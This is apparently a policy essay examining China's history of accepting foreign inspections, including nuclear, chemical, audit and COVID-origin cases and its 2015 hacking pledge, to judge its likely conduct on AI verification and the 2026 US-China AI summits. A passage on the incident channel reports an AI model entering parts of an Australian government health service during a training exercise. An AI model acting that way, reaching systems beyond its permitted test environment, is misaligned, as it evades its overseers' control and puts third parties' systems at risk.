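China's record on climate verification is mildly encouraging about whether it would accept reporting and written questions on AI, but it offers no precedent for letting foreigners into a data centre. The progress on climate also took sixteen years, and AI negotiators probably won't have that long.

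China's next transparency report, due by the end of 2026, could settle part of the measurement dispute. If it fully defines the new measure and gives 2020–25 results on both the old and new basis, the change will look more like a badly explained technical improvement. If it gives only the new figures, the suspicion that Beijing moved the target will be much harder to dispel. Accepting a visit from reviewers in a later round would be a small step beyond what China has allowed so far.

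The coal-based chemical industry is the best test of Beijing's motives. Its output has grown quickly, and it reduces China's dependence on imported oil. A strict limit on the industry would bring no export boom and would improve urban air quality only modestly. If Beijing imposed such a limit before 2030 and kept it when growth slowed, it would have accepted the kind of sacrifice that a compute cap requires.

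## Which inspections and outside checks China has allowed

Foreign inspectors have worked in China for more than thirty years. They have checked uranium at nuclear sites, taken samples at chemical plants and read Chinese auditors' working papers in Hong Kong. But climate reviewers have never taken measurements at a Chinese power station, and Chinese officials have kept investigators from much of the evidence they wanted on the origin of COVID-19. The best available guide to how Beijing treats verification is what it let each group see and what it would have lost by refusing.

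### Nuclear sites that China volunteers

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to declare all their nuclear material and put it under safeguards, but it requires no inspections in the five recognised nuclear states. By 1985 all of these five except China had volunteered some civilian plants for inspection. That September a Chinese delegate surprised the annual conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) by promising that China would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. China signed an agreement in 1988, and the IAEA lists it as in force since 18 September 1989.

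China gives the International Atomic Energy Agency a list of civilian nuclear sites, from which the agency chooses which to inspect. China can remove sites from the list. The agency has chosen only a few, including an enrichment plant in Shaanxi province that uses Russian centrifuges. It has little reason to spend money on more, because even a full account of the uranium at a Chinese power station would give inspectors no information about China's weapons programme, which the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permits.

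China also has an Additional Protocol, in force since March 2002. In a non-nuclear state, such a protocol requires the government to describe its uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and nuclear research, and to let inspectors visit at short notice, so that inspections aren't limited to declared nuclear material. China's version mostly requires it to report its nuclear dealings with non-nuclear states, which helps the IAEA look for secret programmes in those countries. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Safeguards* (2010) stresses that China was the first nuclear-armed state to complete the domestic procedures for bringing its protocol into force. But China had agreed to much less than the United States, whose protocol took effect only in 2009 and contains nearly all the standard obligations, with an exemption for national security.

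Voluntary disclosure has also proved easy to stop. From the late 1990s China told the IAEA each year how much civilian plutonium it held, but it stopped in 2017. At the time, it was building fast reactors and a reprocessing plant, which could also supply plutonium for weapons. Beijing has not explained the change, and because the reports were voluntary, no one could penalize China for ending them.

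### Hundreds of visits to chemical plants

China's most extensive experience of foreign inspectors comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Governments declare the industrial sites that make or use certain chemicals, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check some of the declarations in person. Most declared industrial sites are eligible for inspection, according to guidance from DESNZ, Britain's energy ministry. *China Chemical Overview*, published by NTI, an American research group on weapons of mass destruction, reports that China has more of these sites than any other member.

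The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had carried out 467 inspections in China by the end of 2016. Of the 39 it made that year, 28 were at industrial plants in ten provinces and large cities. In a paper published by the OPCW (2023), China describes training local governments and companies to receive inspectors. China even declares a small laboratory at the army's chemical defence institute, where the Chemical Weapons Convention allows scientists to make tiny amounts of warfare agents to test protective equipment.

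The treaty's rules make these visits tolerable. Inspectors come only to check a declaration, and managers can cover equipment or papers unrelated to it. When inspectors analyse a sample on site, they can set their instrument to report only the chemicals on the treaty's lists, so a company does not reveal its other recipes. Every member accepts the same visits. A country that stayed outside the treaty would lose access to some chemicals, because members may not sell them to non-members.

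The inspections have also served Beijing's interests, because some of them concern chemical weapons that Japanese troops buried or abandoned in China at the end of the Second World War. China's Foreign Ministry says these weapons have turned up in more than 120 places, and the treaty obliges Japan to destroy them. Eleven of the 39 inspections in 2016 concerned these weapons, and the OPCW took members of its governing council to two of the destruction sites in September 2024. These visits are good publicity for the Communist Party, which claims credit for defeating Japan.

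None of this shows that China would let inspectors into a place that another government suspects. The convention allows for this through challenge inspections, which any member can demand almost anywhere on another member's territory. An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's governing council vote against it. No member has ever demanded one. China is not the only country that dislikes these inspections. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse one on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country.

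In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and American warships followed it for weeks. China eventually agreed to a search in a Saudi port, with American advisers present. The searchers found none of the chemicals, and the United States refused to apologise. Chinese officials who remember this have reason to doubt that openness benefits China, because China could prove its innocence only by letting foreigners search the ship and got no credit for doing so.

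### Listening for nuclear tests

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but, like the United States, has not ratified it. The treaty can't enter into force until nine more countries ratify it, including these two. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide network that monitors for explosions and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. Chinese staff operate the network's eleven stations in China.

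For years most of the Chinese stations produced data but did not send them regularly to Vienna. China agreed to send them in 2013, a few months after North Korea's third nuclear test. The South China Morning Post reported at the time that ten stations could take part, including three that detect radioactive traces. The CTBTO's *First station certified in China* (2016) records the first certification in December 2016, twenty years after China signed the treaty. Four more followed within a year, but the certified stations stopped transmitting in 2018.

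The US State Department accused China of blocking data from its monitoring stations. A CTBTO spokeswoman gave a more routine explanation, which The Western Journal's *US Officials Worried China May Be Conducting Illegal Secret Nuclear Tests* repeats from the Wall Street Journal. She said that the testing phase had ended, that the organisation was still negotiating contracts for the stations' continued operation, and that there were almost no interruptions after September 2019. A contract dispute is plausible, but China could have sent the data in the meantime if it had badly wanted to. Relations have since improved, and in October 2025 China's Foreign Ministry (2025) reported that Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, had praised China's progress on certification.

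The most serious test of the system began on 6 February 2026, when American under-secretary of state Thomas DiNanno told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly set off a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. He also accused China of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and of hiding explosions by "decoupling", setting them off in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests.

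Evidence from outside China has not settled whether it conducted a nuclear test in 2020, as the United States alleges. The CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its network had detected two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart at the time Washington named, but said they were too weak to identify. The Norwegian foundation NORSAR found a signal that either an explosion or an earthquake could have produced. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared images of part of the test site from March and late June 2020 and saw no significant change. The Polish research institute PISM reported in *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) that no other government had confirmed the American claim as of mid-February.

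A little arithmetic shows why the question is so hard to answer from a distance. The CTBTO's network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Liang cites an American scientific study which found that a cavity in rock can shrink the apparent size of an explosion 20 to 40 times, and that the best result on record, in salt, was 70 times. A 300-tonne test would therefore look like one of:

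300 ÷ 20 = 15 tonnes, or 300 ÷ 40 = 7.5 tonnes in rock

300 ÷ 70 = about 4 tonnes in salt

The network may be able to detect explosions of a few tonnes or less near an old test site, where seismologists can compare a new signal with past explosions. It might therefore detect even a muffled 300-tonne test there, but seismologists may not be able to tell whether a faint signal came from a bomb or an earthquake, and a smaller muffled test could still escape detection. Rodgers and Bermudez think the geology of Lop Nur suits this kind of muffling, called decoupling, because the site lies in a salt lake, whereas Liang points out that China's past tests there were in granite and other rock. Either way, testers could not be sure in advance how well the muffling would work.

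Once the test ban treaty is in force, members will be able to send inspectors to the site of a suspected test. China made this harder during the negotiations by pushing for a strict vote before any inspection, and it distrusted the use of other countries' spying as grounds for one. Under the final compromise, an inspection needs the support of 30 of the 51 members of the executive council. By contrast, a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it.

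In October, CNN reported that China had proposed reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, which would be a remarkable change if true. According to Guancha.cn, CNN's sources said Beijing and Washington had discussed test sites as well as laboratories, in informal talks around meetings of the five nuclear powers. Phoenix Television carried the foreign ministry's denial three days later, but the denial doesn't rule out a quiet proposal, especially one that Beijing could drop if Washington publicised it. A less impressive visit certainly took place in March 2026, when China showed diplomats from nearly 20 countries around the "816" site in Chongqing, a retired nuclear project that is now a tourist attraction.

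Earlier in the year, Rodgers and Bermudez had proposed visits to Lop Nur and to the American and Russian test sites. A tour of tunnels six years after the alleged test probably wouldn't reveal what happened in 2020 unless the visitors could drill and take samples. But it could make a new test harder to hide, and it would be the first time China had shown a rival a working nuclear weapons site since the accusation. Meanwhile, in late September, the United States set off conventional explosives underground to practise detecting small nuclear blasts (The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026)).

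### Auditors' papers, with $1.5 trillion at stake

The clearest case of China changing its position on foreign inspectors involves company audits. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to check the auditors of every company listed in the United States. Its inspectors select some audits and review the documents behind them. For years they could not do this properly for Chinese companies, because Beijing held that the documents might contain state secrets and that foreign regulators had no right to inspect on Chinese soil.

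*US and Chinese regulators sign landmark agreement on inspection of Chinese audit* (Sassi, Hung and Leung, 2022) traces the stalemate over audit inspections to 2012, when American regulators took action against the Chinese affiliates of the five largest accounting firms. A memorandum in 2013 promised cooperation but did not produce regular inspections. In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, under which a company would lose its American listing if inspectors could not examine its auditor for three years in a row. According to Greenberg Traurig's *US, China Agree on Protocol for American Accounting Regulators*, about 200 Chinese companies were at risk. The law firm Mayer Brown's *PCAOB and China Sign Agreement on Audit Firm Inspections and Investigations* (2022) valued the threatened securities at about $1.5 trillion.

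On 26 August 2022 Beijing gave way and agreed to a protocol that PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) calls the most detailed agreement the board had ever reached with China. Under it, American inspectors would choose which firms and audits to examine without consulting Chinese officials, see complete, unredacted working papers, and question the auditors directly. The board's chair, Erica Williams, said the protocol gave complete access "on paper" (*China-Based Companies*, 2022) and promised to test it before the end of the year.

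More than 30 inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, where the accounting firms had brought the papers. They examined eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm, and found serious deficiencies in seven. In December the board announced that it had been given complete access for the first time. The findings embarrassed the two accounting firms more than the Chinese state, and Beijing did not end the arrangement over them.

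Two things made the deal easier for China to accept. The inspectors would work in Hong Kong, which is part of China but has its own legal system and a long history of foreign business, so no American official needed an office in Beijing. And two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including the oil companies PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. None of them said they were leaving to keep their papers from inspectors, but their departure put some of the most sensitive files out of reach of future inspections.

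The episode suggests that a government that puts growth first will not always resist verification. Beijing wanted its companies to keep their access to American capital, so in this case growth was a reason to let inspectors in. The stakes were also unusually clear, because US law set a penalty and a deadline, and the president could not easily give up the penalty in negotiations.

### The search for the origin of COVID-19

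In May 2020 China supported a resolution at the annual assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) asking the organisation to study the origin of the COVID-19 virus. The WHO cannot enter a country without permission. Its international team reached Wuhan in January 2021, after months of negotiation, and spent the first two of its four weeks there in quarantine.

In the joint study, Chinese scientists collected most of the data and did much of the analysis, and the visitors reviewed the work with them. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member of the team, said the team asked for the individual records of 174 people who fell ill in Wuhan in December 2019 but received only a summary. Without the records, the visitors could not check for themselves whom the first patients had met or whether earlier cases had gone unnoticed. They also spent a few hours at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied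 related viruses, where they could ask questions but had no authority to audit the laboratories.

The joint report described a laboratory accident as "extremely unlikely". The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the day it came out that this possibility needed more investigation and that the team had struggled to get raw data. In July 2021 the WHO proposed a second phase that would include audits of Wuhan laboratories. A Chinese vice-minister of health rejected the plan, saying it showed arrogance towards science. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group reported that China had still not provided hundreds of virus sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information on the laboratories' work and safety.

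Beijing faced very few consequences for refusing. No law threatened Chinese companies, and the WHO needed Chinese cooperation on other diseases. China could also retaliate against governments that asked. After Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, Beijing imposed heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine, though it gave other reasons for them.

Cooperation, on the other hand, could have done the Party great harm. If the evidence had pointed to a laboratory, the Party would have been responsible for an accident that killed millions of people. If it had pointed to the wildlife trade, officials would have had to explain why they had tolerated the trade after SARS, which had also come from animals. American states were already suing China for damages. Performance legitimacy makes this kind of failure dangerous. The case also supports the doubt about the first view, because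 fear of blame led officials to conceal evidence that would have helped to prevent the next pandemic.

Security interests could explain some of the same behaviour. A high-security virus laboratory may do military work or hold research that its scientists want to keep to themselves, and the Trump administration had made accusations about the laboratory before the team arrived. Chinese officials responded by demanding an inspection of Fort Detrick, an American army laboratory in Maryland, which the United States never offered. But military secrecy does not explain why China would withhold records of ordinary hospital patients or lists of market animals. Patient privacy might explain withholding the hospital records, though investigators routinely remove names to protect it. Embarrassment explains withholding both the records and the lists more easily than secrecy or privacy does.

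### Checks that needed no permission

Foreigners have twice measured something in or near China that Beijing would have preferred to leave unmeasured, and both times its conduct improved afterwards.

CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam, destroys ozone, and the Montreal Protocol required every country to stop producing it by 2010. Its concentration in the air should then have fallen faster and faster as old foam and refrigerators leaked the last of it. Montzka and colleagues (2018) found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the fall had slowed instead. They calculated that global emissions were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher after 2012 than before, and suspected new production in eastern Asia.

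Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, located much of it. Stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma measure the air many times a day. When the wind comes from a polluting region, the concentration jumps. The researchers ran weather models backwards to see where each jump had come from, and estimated how much gas each region must have released to produce it. Eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, give or take 3,000, mostly around Shandong and Hebei provinces:

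7,000 ÷ 13,000 = 0.54

That is about half of the global rise. The rest could have come from western China or from other countries that no station covered well enough.

Investigators from a campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency, had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who openly admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. The environment ministry doubted the problem was that large but sent inspectors to foam factories across the country. By 2019 eastern China's emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, below their level before the rise (Park et al., 2021, *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*).

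The case shows that remote detection can work without any inspector entering the country, but conditions were unusually favourable. The gas drifts to Japan and Korea, has almost no legal source that could hide new production, and came from small firms that nobody in Beijing wanted to protect. Even so, the paper that traced the rise to particular provinces appeared about six years after the rise began.

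The other measurements came from an instrument that the American embassy in Beijing set up on its roof in 2008. It measured fine particles, which damage the lungs most, and the embassy began to publish hourly readings on Twitter. At the time, the city reported only larger particles, and its official figures often made the air seem much cleaner. Chinese diplomats complained in 2009 that the difference could confuse the public. In June 2012 a vice-minister for the environment said that embassies publishing such data were breaking international law and should stop. The embassy continued, and China could not remove the instrument because the embassy had diplomatic protection.

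By then Beijing was already changing its policy. During a badly polluted winter in 2011, the property developer Pan Shiyi had asked his millions of followers on the social network Weibo whether the government should publish figures for fine particles, and tens of thousands voted in favour. The city began publishing them in January 2012. A year later 74 cities were publishing them hourly, and the monitoring network eventually grew to well over a thousand stations. The embassy's numbers made the problem hard to deny, but most of the pressure to publish official figures came from Chinese citizens.

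The new network also helped Beijing supervise its own officials. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone and colleagues (2022) found that reported levels of larger particles rose by 35 per cent as soon as automatic instruments began sending readings straight to the central government, which suggests that local officials had been lowering the old figures. An outside check had thus pushed the leadership towards a system that also gave it better information. In March 2025 Washington stopped publishing air data from its embassies, mainly to save money, but the Chinese stations carried on.

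### Which features go with access

Five features might explain why Beijing agrees to an inspection: the other side accepts the same inspection, the inspectors come from an international body, the rules protect secrets, refusing would hurt China, and the findings are unlikely to embarrass the Party. The ratings below are judgements based on the cases above.

| Access sought | Mutual? | Inspector | Secrets protected? | Price of refusal | Risk of embarrassment | Result |
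|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian nuclear sites | Partly | IAEA | Yes, China lists the sites | Low | Low | Access to a few sites |
| Declared chemical plants | Yes | OPCW | Yes | Medium | Low | Hundreds of inspections |
| Test-ban stations | Yes | CTBTO | Mostly | Low | Low | Regular data after long delays |
| Auditors' papers | No | American regulator | Partly | Very high | Medium | Complete access in 2022 |
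| Origin of COVID-19 | No | WHO team | No | Low | Very high | One visit, key data withheld |

Whether an inspector is international seems to matter less than diplomats often assume. Beijing refused to give patient records to the WHO, one of the most multilateral organisations, but let in the PCAOB, which answers to the American government. Using a multilateral body may make routine inspections easier for Beijing to present at home, but it did not secure access in the harder case of the patient records.

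Reciprocity is not essential either, since China accepted the audit deal without sending inspectors to New York in exchange. It may still help with military inspections. Coe and Vaynman's theory gives no reason to expect reciprocity to make inspections less revealing, but a Chinese visit to Nevada would give Beijing American secrets in return and make accepting inspections look less like submission.

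The strongest single piece of evidence about why China accepts inspections points to the penalty for refusing. China resisted audit inspections for about a decade, then accepted them within two years of the delisting law, though little else about the inspections had changed. But a heavy penalty may only secure access that Beijing can tolerate. If the United States had threatened to delist the same companies over access to the Wuhan laboratories, Beijing probably still would not have opened them.

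The effects of protecting secrets and avoiding embarrassment are harder to separate. Every successful check had some way of keeping the most sensitive material out of view, and none threatened the leadership with serious blame. The COVID-19 inquiry had neither advantage, so it could have failed because Chinese officials had secrets to protect, because they feared disgrace, or both. The withheld market lists suggest fear of disgrace, as legitimacy theory would predict, but this is one case.

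Five features with two values each can combine in 32 ways, and the five cases cover at most five of those combinations. Several of the cases also overlap so much that they hardly count as separate tests. The climate reviews add one more success with low embarrassment but nothing new to compare it with. The known cases are also a biased sample, because governments rarely publicise requests they expect Beijing to refuse.

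The IAEA, OPCW and WHO could help by listing every request for access to sites or data that they have made to China since 1990, with the answer and the delay. Even 40 requests would allow comparisons that five cases do not. Until then, the most useful evidence will come from cases that separate factors that usually occur together. If Congress repealed the delisting law and American inspectors kept their access, the penalty for refusing would look less important than it does now. A visit to Lop Nur would be more informative, because the site holds many military secrets but an inspection would vindicate China if it did not test there in 2020. If Beijing then let American scientists take samples in the tunnels, secrecy would be a smaller obstacle than Coe and Vaynman's theory implies. A refusal would be much weaker evidence, because China could have reason to keep inspectors out whether or not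 it had tested.

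## What Beijing has promised on cyber and AI, and how far it has kept its word

The agreement on hacking that Xi and Obama reached in September 2015 is the closest precedent for a promise about AI. Hacking is done in secret with software, it cannot be inspected on site like a chemical plant, and the agreement gave neither side a way to check on the other.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

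Each president promised that his government would not "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets through computer networks to give its companies a competitive advantage. The two governments also agreed to help with each other's hacking investigations, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline for cases that officials could not settle. The pledge still allowed spying for reasons of state. It would not have forbidden a breach that American officials had found earlier that year, in which hackers they believed to be Chinese took the records of more than 21 million people from their government's personnel office.

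The United States had been increasing its pressure on China for more than a year. In May 2014 prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the assets of foreign hackers and of companies that used what they stole. At the end of August, less than a month before Xi's state visit, The Washington Post reported that US officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. Xi sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington, and the two sides settled most of the terms within days. As with the audit inspections, China gave way soon after Washington threatened a penalty.

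The intrusions that outsiders could see became much rarer, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. *Red Line Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, found that successful intrusions by 72 hacking groups it believed to be based in China had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. FireEye attributed the decline to Xi's reorganisation of the army, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure. Xi had his own reason to control army hackers, some of whom may have been stealing for private clients, so the pledge partly committed him to something he was already doing.

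A fall in detected intrusions also overstates restraint if hackers become harder to catch. Suppose that a country's hackers carry out 100 intrusions a month and security companies detect 60 per cent of them. The hackers then halve their activity but become stealthier, so the companies detect only 12 per cent:

100 × 0.60 = 60 detected before

50 × 0.12 = 6 detected after

The companies overstated the fall. To give an example with invented numbers, they would report a fall of 90 per cent when the true fall was 50 per cent. Much of the work passed from the army to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors, who were generally more skilled.

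Signs of cheating appeared early. CrowdStrike, another American security company, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the pledge. In 2017 American prosecutors charged three employees of a Guangzhou company with hacking several firms, including a maker of satellite-navigation equipment a few months after the pledge. The prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government of directing the men, so the case could not prove a breach of the pledge, which covered only theft that a government carried out or knowingly supported.

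In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at America's National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement, although he also said that attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015. A month later American prosecutors charged two men with stealing from dozens of technology companies in association with the Ministry of State Security. China's foreign ministry called the accusations fabricated. By then the ministerial talks had lapsed and the two countries were in a trade war.

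China appears to have partly complied for perhaps two years, then returned to theft in a quieter form. This record is less encouraging than the one on nuclear exports, where Chinese conduct kept improving. One difference is that stolen technology helped Chinese industry grow, whereas selling magnets to Pakistan had earned very little. Another is that Beijing turned its nuclear promises into export laws with licences, but created no comparable public system to police its own hackers. An AI pledge that used the same wording about knowing support would be hard to enforce. If a Chinese company helped a foreign army misuse a model, Beijing could deny knowing about it, and Washington would have to reveal intelligence to show otherwise.

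### Early statements on AI

China's first international commitment on advanced AI was the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which it signed with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories recognised that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm and agreed to keep discussing it. China has kept this commitment, which required little. It nominated Zeng Yi, the researcher who later argued for accepting some delay, to the international panel advising on a scientific report on AI safety commissioned at the Bletchley summit. But it did not join an agreement on testing new models that a smaller group of governments and companies made on the summit's second day, and it did not sign the ministerial statement from the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024.

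American and Chinese officials also held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva that month. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese raised American restrictions on their technology. The two sides did not hold a second session before the Biden administration ended.

In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar promise, and an American official had publicly invited China and Russia to match it. Nobody had threatened China with sanctions, and Biden had only two months left in office. Beijing probably agreed because the promise required almost nothing of China and made it look responsible. Neither side offered the other a way to check its command systems, so nobody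 outside China can say whether Beijing has kept its word.

### Military AI and autonomous weapons

China's conduct two months earlier shows how much the wording and the forum matter. In September 2024, at a conference in Seoul on responsible military AI, 61 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that also called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but China declined to. The blueprint covered the steps that inform a nuclear decision as well as the decision itself, so it could have applied to the software that detects an incoming attack. It also covered many other military uses of AI. Beijing may have objected to that breadth, or to accepting rules at a conference whose hosts were American allies.

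China had endorsed a shorter and vaguer call to action at the first of these conferences, in The Hague in 2023, but it did not join a separate American declaration on military AI that year. When the conference met in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the resulting document, and both China and the United States declined.

The United Nations has held separate talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It then defined such weapons so narrowly that hardly any would qualify. One condition was that nobody could switch the weapon off once it had started. China would give up nothing under such a ban, because no commander wants a weapon that can't be switched off.

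According to The Science Diplomat, governments at the UN talks agreed on 21 November 2026 to start drawing up international rules and gave experts two years to write them, but left open whether the rules would be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia had also resisted binding rules. The conference decides by consensus, so China could have blocked the decision but did not. China has so far committed to negotiate, and its definition will matter more than its vote.

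### An organisation in Shanghai

Beijing has been more ambitious where it can lead. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, probably based in Shanghai, to help countries share the technology and coordinate their rules. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the developing world, at its annual AI conference in Shanghai a year later.

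Such an organisation would give China status and customers without limiting what Chinese companies may build. Weiss and Wallace would expect Beijing to like it, because it would strengthen governments and leave their internal affairs alone. It could still do useful safety work if its members agreed on common tests, and developing countries have good reason to want help they can't get from Washington. But China's enthusiasm for founding an organisation is poor evidence that it would accept restrictions that organisation imposed.

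### The summits of 2026, line by line

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the talks between the two governments. Fudan University (2026) credited the summit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) found "a mutually useful ambiguity" in the two sides' accounts of the visit, as Washington emphasised deals and Beijing emphasised a new doctrine for the relationship.

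The September statements from Washington are much closer to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two English texts, which are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology and one preposition. The White House also reported that both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua used the ordinary Chinese term for AI throughout its list of results.

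The American and Chinese accounts of the November summit in Shenzhen differ more. Trump told NBC that he and Xi wanted at least "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an agreement on military AI, according to Reuters's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither the guardrails nor the military AI agreement.

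| Subject | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology (September) | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout |
| Dialogue (September) | Established, to discuss risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange (September) | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel (September) | Both agreed to set one up | The same |
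| Guardrails (November) | Both want at least a minimum, which they did not define | Not mentioned |
| Military decisions (November) | People must always be involved, and AI must not launch major operations alone | Not mentioned |
| Human control in general (November) | Mentioned only for military decisions | Xi said that AI should always remain under human control |

Chinese officials do publicise security commitments when they want to be associated with them. They published the nuclear pledge after Lima, and in September they announced that the two armed forces would soon sign a memorandum on crisis communication, as Wu reported. This makes Beijing's silence on the military agreement harder to attribute to habit, although Chinese summit reports mostly record what Xi said.

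Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific promise. Xi often says that AI must stay under human control, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) records him saying so at the White House. An American listener could reasonably take this to include weapons. Xi may also have agreed in private but not wanted to bind the army in public. Until Beijing confirms the wider military pledge, it is safer to treat it as an American report and count only the nuclear pledge as accepted.

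Even the American version is loosely worded. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then only of major operations. A person who spends two seconds approving a list of targets chosen by software counts as "involved". Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

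### Whether the dialogue met and the channel works

China's commerce ministry said in September that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Trade negotiators may lack the knowledge to discuss model testing or the authority to speak for the armed forces, and a quarrel over tariffs could stop the safety talks too.

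The November session is harder to confirm. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, the governments had not announced a separate date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump, Bessent and Xinhua did not mention a meeting of specialists or an exchange of testing methods in their accounts of the summit.

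The two presidents discussed the subject in Shenzhen, and The Korea Times had guessed in September that the promised exchange would be the summit itself. If that guess was right, their conversation met the literal terms of the agreement. Officials may have met separately without publicizing it, but nobody has shown that the technical exchange Bessent expected took place.

The incident channel is at a similar stage. In November, Bessent still described it as something the two governments were setting up. They have not announced who will staff it, what counts as an incident or what the side receiving an alert should do. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans had proposed a system for incidents that threaten national security, which would exclude many near misses.

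A case from June 2026 illustrates the problem. OpenAI has said that one of its models entered parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that it found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Because the model had harmed nobody in China, American officials could reasonably decide that Beijing had no need to know. Chinese officials could just as reasonably want to hear about any model that leaves its test environment, since the next one might enter a Chinese network. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

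A hotline also helps only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for talking. This fits the legitimacy argument, because the balloon was a public embarrassment and taking the call could have looked like an apology. An AI accident would often be embarrassing too. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. Regular test calls would be an easy way to start, and announcing them would reveal no secrets.

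### American reluctance

Washington shares the blame for how thin these agreements are. When the September summit ended, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to Stan, Washington has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. In February 2025 China signed the statement from the Paris AI summit, but the United States refused to.

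Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In Shenzhen, on the same day he endorsed minimum guardrails, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Washington had tightened its chip controls three days earlier. Sarah Kreps, who studies technology policy at Cornell University, told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but the value they place on AI for global competition makes strong joint action very difficult.

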